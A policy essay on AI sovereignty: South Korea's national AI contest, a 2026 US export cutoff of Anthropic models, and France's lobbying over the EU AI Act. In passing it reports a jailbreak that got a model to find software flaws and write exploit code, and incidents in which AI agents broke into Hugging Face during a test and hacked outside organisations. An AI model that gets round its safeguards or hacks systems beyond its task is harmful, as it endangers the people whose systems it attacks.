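The same senior leaders argue for both AI and arms. Lee presents them as one programme in his budget speeches, and the budget that parliament passed in December 2026 includes money for AI models that control machines in manufacturing and defence. The science ministry pays for those models from an 800 billion won package that also covers data centres and chips. Otherwise, mostly separate officials manage the two fields. The science ministry runs the model contest, and the defence ministry and its procurement agency handle weapons.

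The companies are mostly different as well. The electronics groups LG and Samsung left arms production in 2004 and 2015. Hanwha, which makes the K9 howitzer, does not lead a team in the contest, and neither do the country's main missile and aircraft makers. So there is little evidence that arms companies invented the case for a national language model, or that AI companies are behind the tank exports. The two industries make similar arguments because both face high development costs and a small home market.

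The contest does have some links to the arms industry, though. Hyundai Motor Group owns both the maker of the K2 tank and 42dot, a software company that joined SK Telecom's team. KAIST is also on that team. Its 2018 promise covers its own research, but anyone who downloads the team's published model can adapt it for a weapon without asking KAIST.

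## The United States cuts off foreign access to frontier models, June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 friendly countries could search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the best AI models for finding software flaws. Many of these organisations supply power, water or communications. About 50 partners had been using the model since April. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including South Korea, Sweden, France, Canada, Japan and India, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's next two models.

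### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released the two models, both versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

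The immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, so for four days selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5. The government evidently trusted its own vetting of users more than Anthropic's classifiers.

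The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5, the stronger model, was back only for a set of American organisations, and the company was still talking to the government about access for its foreign partners. A Swedish or Korean infrastructure operator therefore still had to wait for Mythos 5.

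OpenAI faced a similar limit without a public order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI said that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. Bloomberg put the number given access through Amazon's cloud at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began a general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The limit kept out most Americans as well as foreigners, and nobody lost a tool they were already using.

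### Why using a model had not counted as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

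Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the cutoff. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for a worldwide ban. Officials could argue that a Chinese agency might sign up through a front company in a friendly country, but the letter did not treat companies incorporated in the United States as foreign, so the agency could have used a front company in Delaware instead.

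The greater difficulty is that users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, while the model's trained weights stay on the provider's servers. Export law covers sending an item abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

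Two arguments might still support the order. The first is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival could question the model many times and train its own on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this by pointing out that the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The second, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some individual answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but not the whole model unless the safeguards did not work.

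An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal, and officials could try the same method again.

### The jailbreak and the case for acting

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The letter gave no technical details. The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

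David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreign spies could get everything in the Amazon report from other models despite the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but outsiders with access to those models and the report could check it.

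A stronger case for the order would hold even without this particular jailbreak. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5. In its 2 June announcement, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough to give the public Mythos-level abilities. The company could answer that Fable 5 blocks those abilities, but blocking them also requires safeguards that hold, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. A government that waits for proof of serious harm may act too late, and an 18-day pause does little harm by comparison.

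The way the government acted is harder to defend. It published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Britain lost access even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who could have helped fix the problem. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies.

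Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The limits on OpenAI two weeks later make it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only motive, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

The episode led to stricter safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. The company promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to find and use. Middle powers may benefit from safer models, but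 these promises give them no say in the next decision to withdraw one.

### The rule Washington had dropped

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration had issued a more orderly system of controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. The rule put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time and sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

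| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Directive, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it controlled | Advanced chips, and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any foreign access to two named models |
| Treatment of allies | Preferential access for 18, caps on imported computing power for most others | No exceptions at first |
| How companies learned of it | A published regulation | A private letter to one company |
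| When it took effect | Main duties due after four months | Immediately |
| How it ended | Dropped before the main duties began | Lifted after 18 days |

The diffusion rule put France, Sweden and South Korea in its top tier and Turkey, Israel, the UAE and Poland in its middle tier. Several middle-tier allies complained. But the rule did not cover ordinary use of a model over the internet, so a customer in Warsaw could have kept using Fable 5. The rule might not have covered the model's weights either, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

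Repealing the rule removed a published list of what each country could expect, but it left the 2018 law in place. Although middle powers were no longer subject to a formal ranking that many of them disliked, Washington could still cut them all off by letter.

### The chokepoint effect

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that everybody else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, the banking message service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe, which made it much harder for Iran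 to receive payment for its oil.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to the June order. A few American companies control access to frontier AI, and one letter was enough to cut off the rest of the world. The theory predicts that customers will respond by looking for other suppliers, and that they will do so faster each time access is cut off.

The comparison fits the structure of the market better than Washington's motive. The United States wanted something from Iran, but it demanded nothing from France or Canada in exchange for access to Fable 5. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have been misguided but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That should reassure Europeans about American intentions in June, but they remain just as dependent on American models, and allies can lose access as easily through a mistake as through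 a deliberate decision.

The order was also a clumsy use of a chokepoint. SWIFT could disconnect particular banks, but Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so Americans lost access too. This gave foreigners some protection, because Washington had to answer to those American customers. If AI companies start checking their users' nationality, a cut-off aimed only at foreigners would be easier to impose and could last longer.

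The harm from a cut-off depends on what customers can use instead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If this premium is large and progress is fast, the United States has the means and a reason to ration access. At present, someone who needs help with translation or ordinary programming can switch suppliers without losing much. A bank searching its own software for security flaws would lose more, since open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability.

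### Earlier refusals: supercomputers and satellite navigation

In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license the export of its most powerful computers to the French atomic energy commission, which wanted to use them to help design a hydrogen bomb. The American company General Electric had also just taken control of Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker. In July 1966 President Charles de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry around a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII).

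The plan did little to solve the problem that had helped prompt it. CII sold medium-sized machines for offices and laboratories, not supercomputers, and one of its first products was an American design built under licence. France tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968, before CII had a large computer of its own on the market. In 1976 the government merged CII with its rival Honeywell-Bull, in which an American company held a large stake. CII's choice of products suggests that industrial competition shaped the plan more than the bomb did.

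Jean-Pierre Brulé, a former head of Bull, called French computer policy a 40-billion-franc fiasco in the title of his 1993 book. That is about 6 billion euros at the later conversion rate, unadjusted for inflation. Brulé was hardly a neutral judge, and his figure includes the cost of Bull after its nationalisation in 1982, so the Plan Calcul itself cost much less. The plan's most lasting success was a research institute, now called Inria. In the 1970s its engineers built an experimental network, Cyclades, whose ideas influenced the design of the internet.

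Satellite navigation is a more encouraging precedent. The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until May 2000 they deliberately degraded its civilian signal, which could put a position off by up to 100 metres, and afterwards they could still deny the signal to a region in a crisis. The European Union decided in 2002 to build its own system, Galileo, even though GPS was free and most of its members were American allies. Fear of a cut-off was only part of the reason, because the EU also expected Galileo to bring orders to European satellite makers.

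Private investors were supposed to pay much of Galileo's cost, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. The EU had spent roughly 10 billion euros by December 2016, when the first services began, and has budgeted about 9 billion more for Galileo and a smaller companion system from 2021 to 2027. Galileo provides a civilian signal accurate to about a metre, which most new smartphones use alongside GPS, and an encrypted signal for governments. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, phones relied on GPS and the other satellite systems, and Galileo now gives users the same protection if GPS fails.

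But Galileo created a chokepoint too. Britain had paid more than a billion pounds towards it, yet lost its part in the secure government signal when it left the EU. The British government spent tens of millions of pounds studying a national alternative before abandoning the idea in 2020.

Woodward and Rogoyski consider GPS a close parallel to frontier AI. The parallel convincingly explains why allies duplicate each other's technology, but it makes duplication look more likely to work than it is. Europe could finish more than 20 years after the Americans and still have a good navigation system, but language models go out of date too quickly for such a delay.

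### Speeches, requests and money

Within days, Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who agree on little else, all called for AI sovereignty, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). Europeans also wanted access to American models. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Macron pleaded with the United States to share its best models and warned that American companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off customers, Newsday reported. He also met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

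Much of the spending that people now connect with the cut-off was already planned.

| Step | Date | What it was | Did the cut-off cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund | 2025 | Money | No |
| EU package on technological sovereignty | 3 June 2026 | A plan | No |
| Rio de Janeiro's open-weight model | About 14 June | A release | At most its timing |
| French AI and Digital Council's proposals | 15 June | Advice | Yes |
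| Macron's appeals at the G7 | 15 to 17 June | Speeches and lobbying | Yes |
| British and EU requests for exemptions | By 22 June | Lobbying | Yes |
| South Korea's frontier project | Draft budget 29 May, approved 2 December | Money | Perhaps in part |

Nolan (2026) notes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the EU package came out nine days before the letter. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, mentions the British fund in its analysis of the episode but adds that no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The fund would not be enough to pay for one. It is about a twentieth of what South Korea's frontier project may cost, and even the people running that project do not expect it to match the leading American models.

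The most direct response was to ask Washington for an exemption. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration would refuse Britain's request. Everyone regained access to Fable 5 at the same time, so there is no sign that lobbying won any country special treatment.

South Korea's new funding is the largest on the list, and the cut-off probably made it easier to defend in parliament. But the science ministry had submitted its draft budget two weeks before the letter, so the cut-off may only have given the government a new argument for an existing plan. Budgets and contracts take months to arrange, so some responses may still be coming. Four months after the cut-off, however, Winter-Levy wrote that many governments had "yet to make serious moves of any kind".

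### Whether the order helped Chinese suppliers

Chinese developers reacted faster than any government. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. Zhipu advertised access without borders. Its shares rose as much as 48 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026), and Chinese state media contrasted Beijing's openness with Washington's restrictions. Rio's model, released a day after Zhipu's, was built on one from Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese company, also promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

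Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The advertising was certainly connected to the order, but large models take so long to train and test that the order can have affected only when and how these developers released theirs. They also note that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so it is evidence that customers had alternatives but not that the order caused them to switch. A jump in Zhipu's share price is likewise evidence only of what investors expected customers to do.

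The argument is still plausible, because earlier American controls had similar effects. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, says strict rules encouraged foreign alternatives to American products, including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Turkey also developed its own armed drones after the United States refused to sell it any. Brookings points out that the order undercut Washington's programme to sell American AI abroad. Reinsch warns that loose controls also fail, because some exports will always reach China or Russia, and he sees no good choice between strict and loose controls.

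Users of a Chinese open-weight model can keep the copy they downloaded but could lose access to the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models, for instance after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A middle power that replaces Fable 5 with GLM-5.2 would therefore depend on another foreign government for updates.

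## France, Mistral and the European rules for general-purpose AI

When Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026, France was one of the few middle powers with a serious language-model company of its own. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Within months, the French government was resisting parts of a new European Union (EU) law, the AI Act, partly on the company's behalf. The government's demands and the final law are both public, so readers can check how much safety law France gave up to protect Mistral.

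### The campaign of November 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, as a product-safety law that regulated AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because one model has thousands of uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of all such models, then usually called foundation models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and involve independent experts.

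Spain, which chaired the member states' talks that autumn, wanted stricter rules only for more powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italry rejected even those limited rules, under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed instead that developers follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, short documents on what a model can and cannot do. The paper, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, attributed the risks to the uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. Companies would face penalties only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

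Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same argument in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people write malware in it. But a criminal has to know how to program to write malware in C, whereas a capable model can write it for them.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the access that the two main European startups had to politicians and officials. Mistral, which had only 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding, and President Macron invited it to dinner. Germany's Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves,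 which became the German position.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. In office, he had called for more regulation, but in 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty". ChatGPT had come out in between, which may explain part of the change. French senators criticised O's influence and alleged a conflict of interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

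Competitiveness was sometimes an argument for applying rules more widely. An earlier proposal would have made the code of conduct binding only on the largest providers, which were mostly American. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European providers less, according to The Decoder. They wanted light rules that covered European and American models alike.

A military threat explains very little in this case. Mistral works with the French armed forces, but the EU AI Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

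### What the December deal dropped and kept

Negotiators parted without progress on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Binding duties | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a code as one way to comply |
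| Documentation | All foundation models | Model cards | All general-purpose models, with exemptions for open ones |
| Risk assessment and testing | All foundation models | Left to the code | Only models with "systemic risk" |
| Independent experts | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

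The three governments had asked for no binding duties and no initial penalties for anyone, and they lost on both points. They also ended up with two tiers of models, an arrangement they had said would hurt European companies. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the outcome a victory for the lobbyists because most of the Parliament's binding duties disappeared for most models, and it is right about smaller models.

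Mistral gained most from where the line between the tiers fell. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common approximation puts training at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token. Mistral has not published the amount of training data, but 5 trillion tokens would have required about 4 × 10^23 operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Mistral could therefore release the model without any duty under the Act to test it for dangerous abilities.

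The threshold probably did not protect Mistral for long. In July 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and would cross the threshold if trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models, released a day earlier, on more than 15 trillion. If Mistral used a similar amount, it had a model above the threshold a week before the Act entered into force. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

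The European threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so a model from the Korean contest could exceed the European threshold while staying well below the Korean one.

Macron also lobbied publicly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). The final Act exempts them from much of the required documentation, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

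Mensch later called the final Act "perfectly manageable". In March 2025 he said the rules were "in a workable state" and that Europe had bigger problems, including its fragmented market, according to Bertuzzi (2025). These remarks make the warnings of 2023 look exaggerated, although Mensch was judging the softened law and might have found the Parliament's version much harder to manage. Aleph Alpha, the company Germany had used its influence to support, stopped trying to compete in large language models in 2024, before the rules for such models took effect.

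American companies lobbied hard as well. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to Europe to meet policymakers, and that Google's Sundar Pichai saw three commissioners in one day. In February 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest 15 million euros in Mistral and distribute its models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were already negotiating while Mistral was lobbying against strict rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

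The final deal doesn't look like one Microsoft would have designed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the only system above the threshold at the time was GPT-4, made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions. Mistral had its own reasons to want fewer rules, so overlapping interests are enough to explain the lobbying.

### What the code of practice restored

The Act sets out the duties for models with systemic risk in a few general sentences. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

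The code's safety chapter specified much of what the December deal had left vague. It covers models that help with biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must judge whether the risks are acceptable and must not go ahead with a model if they aren't. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions, which revives part of the Parliament's demand for independent experts in a weaker form. The code restored no comparable requirements for models below the threshold.

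Mistral signed the whole code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, also included Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere but no Chinese developer. Mistral, whose lobbyists had fought binding rules, thus accepted more detailed rules than Meta would. The week before it announced that it would sign, Mistral had joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and dozens of other companies in asking for a two-year pause. Signing may have been the easier choice once a pause looked unlikely, because companies that don't sign still have to show the Commission how they comply.

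Schwab and colleagues point out that the code has limited legal force. Following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't guarantee it, and companies that have not signed can meet the Act's general duties in another way. No harmonised technical standard for these models exists yet.

### The delays of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws. The part on AI, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The main dates come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

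| Rules | Original start | New start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to investigate and fine model developers | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people | None | December 2026 |

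In 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to a code of conduct. By August 2026 the EU had done nearly the opposite, making its rules for models enforceable and delaying most of its rules on risky uses for a long time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and unprepared national authorities. That was a real problem, since companies cannot easily comply with unfinished standards, but it does not explain all the changes. Lawmakers also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and removed machinery from the products that face the full high-risk rules. Those changes look like help for European industry. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank who wrote the EU's main report on its lagging competitiveness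 in 2024, called for a pause on the high-risk rules two months before the Commission proposed one.

The United States was also applying pressure, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, but concern about competitiveness at home explains the package better. American pressure would probably have weakened the rules for general-purpose models most, because they fall mainly on American companies. Those rules stayed on schedule, and lawmakers gave the Commission's AI Office more power. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office now has sole responsibility for products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendments weakened the rules for models in one respect, by removing the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU.

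American pressure may matter more for enforcement, where officials have discretion. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

### First tests of enforcement

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines. It has a small staff for this work. According to a Commission official, 34 people work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

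The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, agents running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The EU is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

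Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. One difficulty is the research exemption, which negotiators clarified in December 2023. It means the Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers were mostly thinking of universities and startups at the time, but the exemption could also cover an agent that escapes from a company's test, even though the damage is the same as if a customer had been using it.

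By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, about the number of incidents, their effects in Europe and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

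### Who kept the Seoul promises

A company can behave better than its government requires, so company practice has to be judged separately. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to state which risks would be intolerable, how it would test for them, and when it would stop developing or releasing a model. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories.

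| Home of the company | On METR's list | Not on METR's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Middle powers | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

The three middle-power frameworks vary a lot. G42's framework sets capability thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, much as American companies do. Naver promised to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. Cohere's framework focuses on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code, and covers catastrophes in much less detail.

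Fewer companies report results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish long reports on whether a new model could help with biological weapons or hacking, though not always on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its full report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul promise. None of the six middle-power signatories seems to have published anything as detailed by the end of 2025. Cohere has reported tests for harmful content, and the report on K2 Think, which G42 helped release, covers refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Those tests measure how well the safeguards work, not what an open-weight model like K2 Think can do without them.

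In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that, in its tests, two of Mistral's models were far more likely than OpenAI's or Anthropic's to give dangerous chemical and biological information. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it had a reason to publicise them. Mistral signed the code, so it must now give the AI Office a safety framework for any model above the threshold. But the code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may learn little.

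American companies lead partly because they build the most dangerous models and face the most scrutiny, and because California has required the largest of them to publish frameworks since January 2026. A company with weaker models could reasonably do less testing, but it could still have published a short framework explaining why its models pose little risk, as it had promised.

### Whether Europe is typical

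Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of these four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

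The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow self-assessment and only six are binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract conflicts with this count, because it says only the EU has such a duty. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

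So Europe is far from typical. The authors acknowledge that some of its lead comes from their method, because they built their categories partly from the AI Act. But the difference in legal force is too large for their method to explain.

If protecting a national developer were the main cause of weak rules, countries without one should have the strongest rules. The demanding bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile offer only weak support for this, because none had passed and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. South Africa has no leading developer and no rules of this kind, while South Korea has several developers and a binding law. Canada, the home of Cohere, fits the theory better. An expert there told the researchers that the government prefers sectoral rules because it prioritises commercialising AI.

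All of France and Germany's binding rules for general-purpose AI come from the EU, and this probably did more than anything else to limit Mistral's influence. If France had been writing a national law in 2023, its government could have adopted the code of conduct it wanted, but in the EU it needed allies. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, but it takes at least four member states to block a law, and the Parliament also had a say. A middle power that writes its AI law alone has no such check on the influence of its leading company.

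### What a state learns from owning a developer

There is a serious case that national developers strengthen regulation. Officials who have never worked with people who train models may not know which tests are feasible or when a company is being evasive. A local developer trains specialists whom the state can hire, and the state can inspect that developer without asking a foreign government. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI. Belli warns that a country without people able to modify or audit open technology remains passively dependent on it, though he does not argue that every state needs its own developer.

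Mistral also has some political value for the regulators, because President Trump could more easily portray the AI Act as an attack on American companies if no European company had to follow it.

Britain is the best evidence that a country can have expertise in advanced AI without owning the companies that build it. Its AI Security Institute tests the leading American models and has helped to check their safeguards, although no British-owned company builds anything comparable. Britain does benefit from having Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, even though an American company owns it. The institute lacks legal power, so it tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes. The EU has strong legal powers but few specialists, and has promised to fund more capacity for evaluation by 2027.

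Experts from a national developer can also bring its interests into government. South Korea's science minister came from LG's AI laboratory and then ran a contest in which LG competed. In France, Cédric O moved in the opposite direction, from the ministry to Mistral. In November 2023 the French government had closer contact with a model developer than almost any other European government did, and it used what it learned to argue against binding rules.

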